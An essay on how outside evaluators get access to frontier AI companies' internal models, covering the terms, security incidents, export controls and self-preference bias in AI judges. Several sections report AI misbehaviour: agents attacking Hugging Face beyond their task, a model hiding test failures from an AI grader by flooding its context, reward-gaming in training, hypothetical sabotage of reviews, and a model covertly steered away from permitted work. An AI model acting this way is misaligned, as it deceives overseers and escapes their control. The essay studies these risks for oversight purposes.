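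These replies leave room for serious disagreements, because a trade secret can also be evidence about risk. For example, Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment to avoid showing other developers how to go faster. METR had begun that work before Anthropic announced the tiers, so the same rules may not have applied.

Even "narrowly defined" redactions can remove a great deal. A rule that protects only trade secrets might hardly affect a report on whether a company enforces its safety procedures, but it affects a report on research speed much more, because the techniques that make research faster are the trade secrets. METR has the right to object in public, and readers would then learn that something important is missing, but that wouldn't help them check the conclusion.

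Companies can also influence a report without a formal veto. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI began as a two-day visit and grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that, apart from redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

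They also said that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Evaluators who depend on invitations have a reason to be careful about what they say, even when their contract doesn't restrict it.

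### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said these first assessments supported its commitments under an accord that AI companies signed at the White House. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors would get model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff, depending on the job. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for a secure on-site workplace, settling disputes, and "cool off periods".

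Apollo has published the most about its terms. Six of its staff are to spend four months inside OpenAI looking for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions:

1. Does training give models an incentive to subvert these controls?
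2. Can tests get models to do it?
3. Does it happen when OpenAI's staff use the models?
4. Could people detect the reasoning behind it?

For the first question, Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and study code, datasets and training run results, including available records of the model's reasoning and rewards. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything just because it makes the company look bad.

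Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them.

The terms on employee statements are stricter. The blogger Zvi quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring tool during part of a training run. If Apollo finds the gap in the tool's records, it can report the gap. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it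 can't publish what the engineer said.

This rule is defensible, since an employee can be mistaken or know only part of the story. But some of the most useful information inside a company may exist only in employees' memories. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest people. If someone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore couldn't use this route to raise a concern without OpenAI knowing.

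METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample checkpoints and study records of what the model did in training and testing, and the run's monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment covers less than METR proposed in October. The two have also tentatively agreed on a broader assessment of monitoring, but have not yet decided what it will cover.

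Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It has access to selected public and unreleased models, test results and safety documents, but can't publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would have access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

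Goodfire's role looks less like outside oversight, and Zvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Its researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. They will monitor training runs and help debug them, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what they learn.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

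Several AI safety researchers said the November agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also thought only two of the four could talk to employees. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

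OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for embedded evaluation yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they hear informally.

That may be a fair defence of a first attempt, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has kept the promise. An ordinary employee doesn't need the company's permission for each substantive conversation with a colleague. Zvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

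The argument had intensified in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Zvi, OpenAI gave as its reason that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether this justified dismissing them. The three say OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise.

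One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during the week of the dismissal, and asking colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised so much. Another, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators, called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

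These accounts are compatible, since the researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule and still be right about the promise. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to outsiders, which would make the approved conversations less useful too.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December) reports that Apollo itself has since complained about the limits. It quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". If OpenAI continues to do so, Apollo could hardly answer its own questions about how models behave when staff use them. Transluce doesn't regard its access as "employee-level" either, according to the report.

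| Evaluator and company | Time | Models and documents | Who controls publication | Use of internal models as tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Best internal models, raw reasoning, private information | METR, but companies could redact or leave silently | No permission mentioned |
| METR with OpenAI, on GPT-5.6 Sol | Length not given; June 2026 report | Final and "railfree" versions, raw reasoning, questionnaire answers | OpenAI had to approve the post | No permission mentioned |
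| METR with Anthropic (third tier) | No end date given | Internal systems, with three exclusions | METR, with narrow redactions | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| SecureBio with Anthropic (first tier) | Length not given | One chapter of a risk report, with limited access | Anthropic has to approve | Unclear |
| Apollo with OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training records and staff | Apollo, after redactions | "Tools and compute" for testing |
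| METR with OpenAI, on its largest training run | Length not given | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | METR, after redactions | Unclear |
| Transluce with OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and results | No public results on internal-only models | "Tools and compute" for testing |
| Goodfire with OpenAI | Length not given | The inner workings of models in training | Goodfire, after redactions; mostly for OpenAI's staff | Unclear |
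| UK AISI with OpenAI | Weekly testing from May 2025 | Models, safeguards and non-public tools | Unclear | No, to Nardo's knowledge in July 2026 |

### Can evaluators put internal models to work?

On its website, METR lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens, and says it uses these for "evaluations, research, and engineering". It must therefore use some of the companies' models as tools, in addition to testing them.

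The statement leaves out the amounts, the conditions, and whether the tokens work on internal models or only on public ones. "Access" could mean permission to test an unreleased model, while "tokens" could mean free use of a model that anyone can buy. This reading is more likely because Nardo believed in July that METR couldn't use the best internal models to speed up its own research. If so, the tokens reduce METR's costs but don't let it use a new model before the public can.

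Free tokens can still be worth a lot. OpenAI's researchers spend about $600 each a day on tokens, and some spend more than $7,000, according to ITPro. Four months is about 85 working days, so giving Apollo's team of six the same average allowance would cost around $300,000, or about $3.6 million at the higher rate. An evaluator allowed to use the same models as employees could get much less from them if it had to pay for its own tokens.

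Outsiders have already used AI to analyze a company's private records. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, as they wrote in a report quoted by Mother Jones. They considered the agents much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

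Mother Jones doesn't identify the model behind these agents. If it was a public model, a newer internal one might have made fewer of these mistakes. If it was OpenAI's best internal model, wider access to it would have helped less than the proposal's supporters hope, since it made these mistakes. Either way, the investigation shows that a company can let outsiders use AI on confidential material when there is too much of it for people to read.

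METR's position inside Anthropic offers the best chance for outside evaluators to regularly use an internal model as a tool. In its October proposal, METR said that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Anthropic employees routinely use internal models in their work, so a METR evaluator with the same systems as the risk assessment teams might have the same AI help. Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits, but doesn't say whether METR can use internal models. A company could easily give an evaluator a laptop and access to documents without its newest AI assistant.

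OpenAI's terms are ambiguous too. The company promises Apollo and Transluce the "tools and compute" they need for independent testing. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said that assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive "tools and models our researchers use". This could mean an internal model that searches training records, or only ordinary testing software and an unreleased model to test. Even in the first case, the access is for testing particular claims about OpenAI's models. If the agreements include the sample confidentiality clauses that OpenAI published in 2025, assessors can't use unreleased models for their other work.

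Permission to use a model inside one company also wouldn't cover an evaluator's work elsewhere. METR could ask Anthropic's internal model to search Anthropic's files without the files leaving the company. To use the same model on OpenAI's confidential records, METR would have to put those records into a competitor's system, which OpenAI would be unlikely to accept. METR would need a separate agreement to use the model for research in its own office, such as designing new tests or studying older models.

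Current access doesn't match the proposal very well. Its author wanted AI help for people who scrutinise system cards and risk reports. SecureBio is doing that work on the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August report, but it is in the tier with the least access. Unless Anthropic gives it access to a model with fewer safeguards, it may have to rely on public models whose biology filters could interrupt the work.

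## What are the security and misuse risks of handing over the best models?

If Anthropic gave SecureBio access to a model with weaker biology filters, it would have to trust SecureBio's staff and rely on the security of their laptops, passwords and cloud accounts. A thief who can't break into a large AI company may be able to break into a non-profit that uses the company's models.

The possible damage depends on the kind of access. Evaluators who work through an API can't leak a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If someone steals their API key (the password that lets a program use the model), the company can cancel it as soon as anyone notices, but it can't get stolen weights back.

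### Theft

In August, METR (2026) described two security incidents it had in the first half of the year. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server. A flaw in the researcher's AI-written web application silently switched off the login check, so anyone on the internet could reach the agents for several days. An attacker got one of them to reveal METR's key for a company's public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

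METR was slow to notice because its evaluations use huge numbers of tokens and often produce strange errors. The company had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to alert anyone, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on the key.

In May, METR received a tip that attackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their logins. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results through its public transcript viewer. The database was meant to cover only public models but also held some outputs from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw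 or seen any private data.

METR called both incidents near misses. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems, and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys.

METR already had strict rules for unreleased models. A month before the theft, it explained that only the researchers evaluating such a model can generate or read its outputs, and that everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026). The researcher whose server was attacked had no access to unreleased models, so the thief couldn't reach them.

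These rules suit access granted for studying a model, where a few people test it for a few weeks. They would be harder to follow if everyone used an internal model as a daily assistant. Researchers would then want to use it for quick experiments like the one that exposed the key, and the next stolen key might give the thief access to an unreleased model.

In April, a small group in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, although the model was available only to selected organisations. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic, and that the group used this member's credentials. According to Fortune (2026), they guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. They reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic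 saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

### Misuse

A thief or a dishonest evaluator could do more harm with an internal model if it lacked the usual safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5, with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

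A reviewer comparing the tables in a system card doesn't need that ability, so a company could lend them its best internal model with the cyber safeguards switched on. The safeguards would sometimes get in the way. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a trick that gets slightly past them still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. In June it added a classifier that also blocks ordinary coding and debugging more often, which could interrupt a reviewer who is re-running an experiment.

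The company could lift only the safeguard that gets in the way of an evaluator's work, such as the biology filter for SecureBio or the restrictions on AI research for METR. Companies already make exceptions like this for cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how both companies choose which defenders can use their most capable models, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces plans to expand its verification programme. A commenter on Nardo's post in mid-2026 knew of no similar programme for AI research.

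In June, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to Fortune (2026). Adding five evaluators would have increased that number by about 2.5%. But the evaluators with the best reasons to ask for weaker safeguards often work on the most dangerous subjects. SecureBio, for example, would ask for a model that discusses pathogens freely, which is also the model a thief would most want.

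### Trade secrets

Even without a model's weights, a rival could copy some of its abilities by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Distillation requires many outputs, and the raw chain of thought is especially valuable because it contains the reasoning steps as well as the answer. METR gives hidden chains of thought the same protection as the outputs of unreleased models.

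The March theft shows how much text someone could collect before anyone noticed. At $25 per million tokens, $600,000 would buy 24 billion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Kapoor and colleagues collected from 21,730 agent runs. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that US officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company.

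Scaffolds are easier to copy than models because a rival could imitate a scaffold's instructions and tools without training anything. An evaluator who has studied a good scaffold could describe much of it from memory.

Even the existence of an unreleased model can be a secret. METR's confidentiality policy warns staff that confirming they don't have access to something can reveal information. It also lists forecasting on public prediction markets as a possible slip if an employee might have inside knowledge of the subject.

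A company can reduce most of these risks when an evaluator only wants to use a model as a tool. A spending cap would prevent large-scale distillation. The company could hide the raw chain of thought, which evaluators often need when checking a model for signs of deception but not when using it to summarise a document. It could also run the scaffold on its own servers, so that the evaluator sees the results but not the code.

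Restrictions on whom an evaluator can work for are more burdensome. If a company imposed a six-month cooling-off period after a four-month assessment, the evaluator could not work for its competitors for ten months. METR, which now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, would need a separate team for each.

That may be reasonable for someone who has read training records. It's harder to justify for someone who has used an internal model to check a published card, because they learn how well the model reads but little about how the company built it.

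### Agents that go beyond their task

An evaluator can also lose control of a model without anyone stealing it, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the outside investigation covered only part of what happened, leaving out earlier episodes during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

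If a company with OpenAI's resources can fail to contain its agents, a small non-profit could too. In August METR said that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is reassuring, but it is preliminary and METR was reporting on its own tests.

Outsiders can also misread accounts of such tests. US Senator Mark Warner said that the director of the National Security Agency had described Mythos breaking into classified systems during testing. Warner's remarks led to speculation about a real intrusion. GovCon Wire, citing other outlets, reports that an official later said the remarks referred to authorised testing of the agency's internal networks.

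The danger depends on what the evaluator asks an agent to do and what the agent can access. To study a model's hacking ability, an evaluator has to give it hacking tools and something to attack. An agent that reviews a risk report needs only copies of the relevant files and perhaps a program for calculations. The evaluator can keep it off the open internet and away from passwords and keys.

Literature searches are an exception, because the agent needs to use the web. The evaluator could have one agent do the searching, without access to the confidential files, and pass the results to a second agent that reads those files. This takes more effort to set up, but a malicious web page can't trick the searching agent into sending out files it can't access.

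### Government limits

A company may not be free to share a model even if it wants to. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

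| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposed the licence requirement, and Anthropic suspended both models |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls on both models |
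| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide, while Mythos 5 was available only to a set of US organisations |
| 21 August | Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 was available in its Claude Security product |

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and said that other public models could do the same. Anthropic later tested eight other models, and all of them could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. This account comes from Anthropic, which opposed the order, but US CAISI also tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong.

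The controls ended after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future releases, according to 9to5Mac. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Mythos was still limited to approved US institutions in late July. An evaluator in London or Oslo might therefore have been unable to use it even if Anthropic had been willing to share it.

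The legal basis for the order is uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department previously said using cloud software remotely is not an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that authority now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

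The government had said it wouldn't enforce an older control on the weights of the most advanced models, and a new Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November removed that control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the rule's new restrictions on advanced chips and remote computing power. It doesn't appear to settle whether letting a foreign evaluator use a model counts as an export. If it does, the evaluator would need permission both to study a model and to use it as a tool.

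Fable was unavailable for 19 days, nearly as long as the 21 days METR took to review the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. Parts of the National Security Agency also reportedly lost access to Mythos in the interruption. A reviewer who relies on one company's internal model should therefore be able to finish the work with another company's public model. An evaluator with foreign staff could also ask in advance to join the government's list of trusted partners, since the June exemption covered partners' foreign employees.

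### How much risk would a few outsiders add?

AI companies already accept the risks of theft and misuse when they give their own staff access to models. In a comment on *Model access for third-parties*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the added risk from outsiders is what matters. He thinks companies could share models without increasing the actual risk much if the outsiders were far fewer than the employees with access, perhaps a fifth as many.

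He also expects sharing to become easier. Companies will want to rely less on trusting every employee, so they will build systems that stay secure even if an adversary gets an employee's level of access. The same systems would protect them from untrustworthy outsiders.

If 3,000 employees use an internal model and all users are equally likely to cause a leak, giving 60 outsiders access would raise the risk by 2%. At Greenblatt's ratio, 600 outsiders would have access and the risk would rise by 20%, which is harder to dismiss. Sixty outsiders would also raise it by 20% if each were ten times as likely as an employee to cause a leak.

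Counting the people with access can be a misleading way to judge the risk, though, because the METR and Mythos incidents both began with a weakness at a particular organisation. Sixty evaluators spread over ten non-profits would bring ten new sets of laptops, cloud accounts and contractors, and an attacker would need a weakness in only one. If all sixty used the AI company's laptops and systems, there would be no new networks to attack, and Greenblatt's comparison with employees would be much more accurate.

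The argument is also weaker for some kinds of access. Greenblatt himself warns that letting outsiders fine-tune a model could expose sensitive intellectual property and create a significant extra risk of misuse. Fine-tuning might let a user train away a model's refusals, rather than having to get around them with prompts, one request at a time.

Greenblatt thinks companies might eventually restrict their best models to a shrinking group of staff, possibly in secret. If only 50 employees could use a model, giving access to a fifth as many outsiders would mean ten people, which might leave room for only one team of evaluators.

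A company could also refuse even a 2% increase in risk. It accepts risk from employees because their work brings in money, whereas an evaluator's work may delay a product or embarrass the company. For the public, the same small risk might be well worth taking if a better review catches a dangerous model.

### Protective arrangements and their costs

Embedding evaluators in the company is the most direct way to avoid adding a vulnerable network. Their files stay on the company's systems, and its staff can cut off their access at any time. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, March 2025) called on-site work the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". METR's work inside Anthropic and Apollo's inside OpenAI show that on-site work has since become feasible, at least for teams of six.

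This means evaluators have to travel and do without some of their usual software, and they can't bring in another company's confidential files. An organisation with ten employees may struggle to send even two of them away for months.

Remote access is more convenient but requires identity checks. The company approves an organisation, then each person in it, and gives each person their own login that works only on approved devices. Checking a few dozen named people is much easier than checking the nationality of every customer, which Anthropic couldn't do in June. The checks are a nuisance if a reviewer wants a specialist to spend an afternoon on one section of a card, because the specialist will need approval too.

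Individual logins also let the company record who sends each request, limit each person's usage, and investigate sudden changes. A cap of $1,000 a day would have reduced METR's loss over three weeks from about $600,000 to $21,000. But a cap that low might also stop a legitimate evaluation, so the company would have to raise it for large jobs. Logging may also let the company see which of its claims a reviewer is checking.

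Studying a model's internal workings takes more elaborate protection. Tlaie and Farrell distinguish four levels of access. "Black-box" evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs, and "grey-box" evaluators also see some of its internal activity. "De facto white-box" access lets evaluators run any analysis on the model but not copy it, and "white-box" access also lets them copy it.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a way to provide the third level through confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a computer is working on it. The evaluation would work roughly as follows:

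1. The company loads the model into a protected part of the computer, which even the computer's operator can't read.
2. The hardware produces a signed record of the software it is running, so that both sides can check that nobody has changed it.
3. The evaluator requests measurements of the model's internal activity through a standard interface that never reveals the weights.
4. A final filter controls which results leave the system and how much information they contain.

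The underlying hardware is ready for use, according to the proposal, but someone still has to build and test the interface for evaluators. Even if the interface works well, evaluators could make only the measurements it supports. This could seriously limit interpretability research, where unexpected results often raise questions nobody had planned to ask.

Using a model as a tool requires only black-box access, so none of these measures are needed to protect the weights. Confidential computing could still help protect the evaluator's files. With it, METR could in principle run Anthropic's model on OpenAI's records without letting Anthropic's staff read them. But the staff then couldn't read METR's requests to look for misuse either, so they would have to rely on automatic filters inside the protected system.

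The simplest case is a reviewer who wants help with a published system card. Because the card is public, the company only has to protect its model and scaffold. It can do this by giving the reviewer a personal login with a spending cap and running the scaffold on its own servers.

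## Can reviewers rely on a model supplied by the company under review?

A personal login to a model on Anthropic's servers would protect Anthropic well, but the reviewer might then be asking Claude to find mistakes in a card that Claude helped write. The reviewer would depend on the model to judge its maker's work fairly, and even an honest company could supply a biased model without knowing it. The reviewer would also depend on the company to keep supplying the model, and the company could withdraw even an excellent one after a critical review.

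### Does a model favour its own work?

When researchers use language models to grade answers, the models often rate their own answers too highly, a bias called self-preference. This is hard to measure because a strong model may rank its own answer first simply because it is the best one. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing how different models ranked the same answer.

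Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. All eight favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. Revealing the names reduced this bias by about 0.09 places. With the names hidden, the models may have been responding to a familiar style, or to the same reasoning that had led them to their own answer.

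Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a self-preference test. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the card, the test measured whether Claude models rated a transcript more favourably when told that Claude had written it. The effect was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and larger for two smaller models. The small effect is reassuring about favouritism toward work labelled as Claude's, but a model could pass this test and still have the bias that Ansari and colleagues found with names hidden.

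Reviewers more often need a model to check whether a particular claim is wrong than to rank things. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied a task closer to this, in which models judged whether outputs met criteria that a program could verify, such as containing no commas or passing a software test. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failing output if it was their own. At that rate, a judge that missed 2 of 20 flaws in an unrelated model's work would miss 3 of 20 in its own.

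On the coding tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so both rates were probably low despite the large ratio between them. The difference may also come less from favouritism than from repeated mistakes, since a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code could misunderstand it again when checking.

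Some models judge their own answers more harshly than other models' answers. Llama 4 Maverick did so in Pombal and colleagues' medical test, and *UDA* (2025) reports that judges on one benchmark ranged from under-rating their own answers by 38% to over-rating them by 90%. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to choose between answers of about equal quality, and found that the more capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more biased. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a company's best internal model will be fairer than its public one.

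How a reviewer asks the question matters. Yang and colleagues cut the bias by 31.5% on average by having models compare answers on one quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judged an action as safer when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own. In one experiment, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction. The effect was much weaker when another model had produced the action, and just telling a model that it was the author didn't cause it. A reviewer who has drafted a critique with a model should therefore ask the model to check it in a new conversation.

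None of these studies tested reviews of system cards, and outsiders don't know how much of a card was written by AI. The studies suggest that some bias is likely, but they don't show how many flaws it would hide from a reviewer.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A reviewer could avoid self-preference by using another company's model, but that model might make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random.

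Coming from the same company raised models' agreement in their errors by only about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on another, after adjusting for accuracy. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, and that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, one Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate.

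Most of those models are now old, but the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, often because one wrong option was especially attractive. The equivalent in a system card would be a weak argument that sounds convincing.

Reviewers should not settle disagreements between models by majority vote. In the same test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Unlike someone taking an exam, a reviewer can investigate which model is right. If one model flags a problem with a claim and fourteen don't, the reviewer should check the claim, though more time will then go to false alarms.

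### When models help to evaluate themselves

Companies already use their models to prepare the evidence in system cards. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could tamper with its own tests, and that staff in a hurry might accept code they didn't fully understand.

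Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. This reasoning is somewhat circular if the model had helped repair any of the tests used to look for such goals.

Anthropic had an earlier model, Opus 4.7, summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8's training and rate each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. The tools also summarised earlier summaries, so if the model left something out early on, nobody reading the final version would see it. Several researchers read summaries and some of the transcripts behind them. They learned that in about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to satisfy the grader in ways that departed from the task.

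Anthropic also used two models, Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7, to probe Opus 4.8 in about 1,300 scenarios each. The two generally agreed, and relying on either one alone wouldn't have reversed any significant comparison between models. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if one of them had come from another company. An outside reviewer who borrowed another Claude model to check the results would be adding a third checker from the same family.

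### Could a model slant a review on purpose?

The biases measured so far don't require a model to have any aim of its own. A misaligned model might do worse by deliberately leaving out the evidence most damaging to itself or its successors. This is still a hypothesis, and none of the studies above found a model doing this in an outside review.

A model may also try to manipulate an AI reader just to get its work accepted. This apparently happened in a case described in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8. The model learned that an AI grader had seen signs of failing tests in its work, and decided that the grader was wrong. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and produced a large volume of clean output to push the earlier failures out of the 400 kilobytes that the grader could read. The same trick could fool a reviewer's AI assistant.

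*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test for deliberate sabotage. The researchers put models in simulated scenarios as research assistants at an AI company, looked for attempts to undermine safety research, and tested the models for evaluation awareness. An evaluator could adapt this method by giving a model a file containing evidence of the model's own misbehaviour and checking whether the model includes that evidence in its review.

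Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.8 measured "self-serving bias", which covers subtle favouritism towards the model itself or its developer. The company reports that Opus 4.8 improved substantially over Opus 4.7 on the group of measures that includes this one. An outsider could repeat the test using a rival's model to probe and score Opus 4.8.

Sabotage matters most when a model is used to review the claim that it has no harmful aims itself. A reviewer could trust its verdict only if the claim were true. The model's aims matter much less when it is checking the arithmetic in a table, because a person can verify what it reports.

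### Depending on the company

A company that runs the model can usually see what the reviewer asks it, and so learn which claims look weak and how the criticism is developing. This would matter little in METR's reviews of Anthropic, since METR already sends Anthropic its drafts, but it would matter more for a critic working without the company's cooperation, because the company could prepare a rebuttal in advance. If the critic uploaded a document that an employee had leaked, the company could also discover the leak.

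The company can also change the model it supplies. In the card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic announced that in a narrow set of cases it would alter requests and steer the model away from helping with frontier AI development, without telling the user. thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company fixed this within 48 hours after a strong negative reaction, and users now see when it switches them to an older model. The restriction shows that a supplier can make a model less useful in ways a user would struggle to notice, though it wasn't aimed at reviewers. People knew about it only because Anthropic had disclosed it.

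Companies would also choose who gets access. They could favor friendly evaluators without meaning to, because staff naturally help people whom they know and whose work they find useful. A group trying to show that a company is reckless would probably get access last. Evaluators with a better model could publish more and win more grants, so over time the companies' choices would influence which evaluators grew.

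Free computing, such as the tokens that METR accepts, also creates a financial tie. If an evaluator with a budget of $5 million came to rely on $1 million worth of free tokens a year, losing them would force it to raise 20% more money or do less work. The evaluator would know this even if the company never threatened to withdraw the tokens.

One reply is that borrowing a company's model changes little, because evaluators already depend on the companies. Nobody outside OpenAI can test an unreleased OpenAI model or read its training records unless OpenAI agrees, and METR has admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement.

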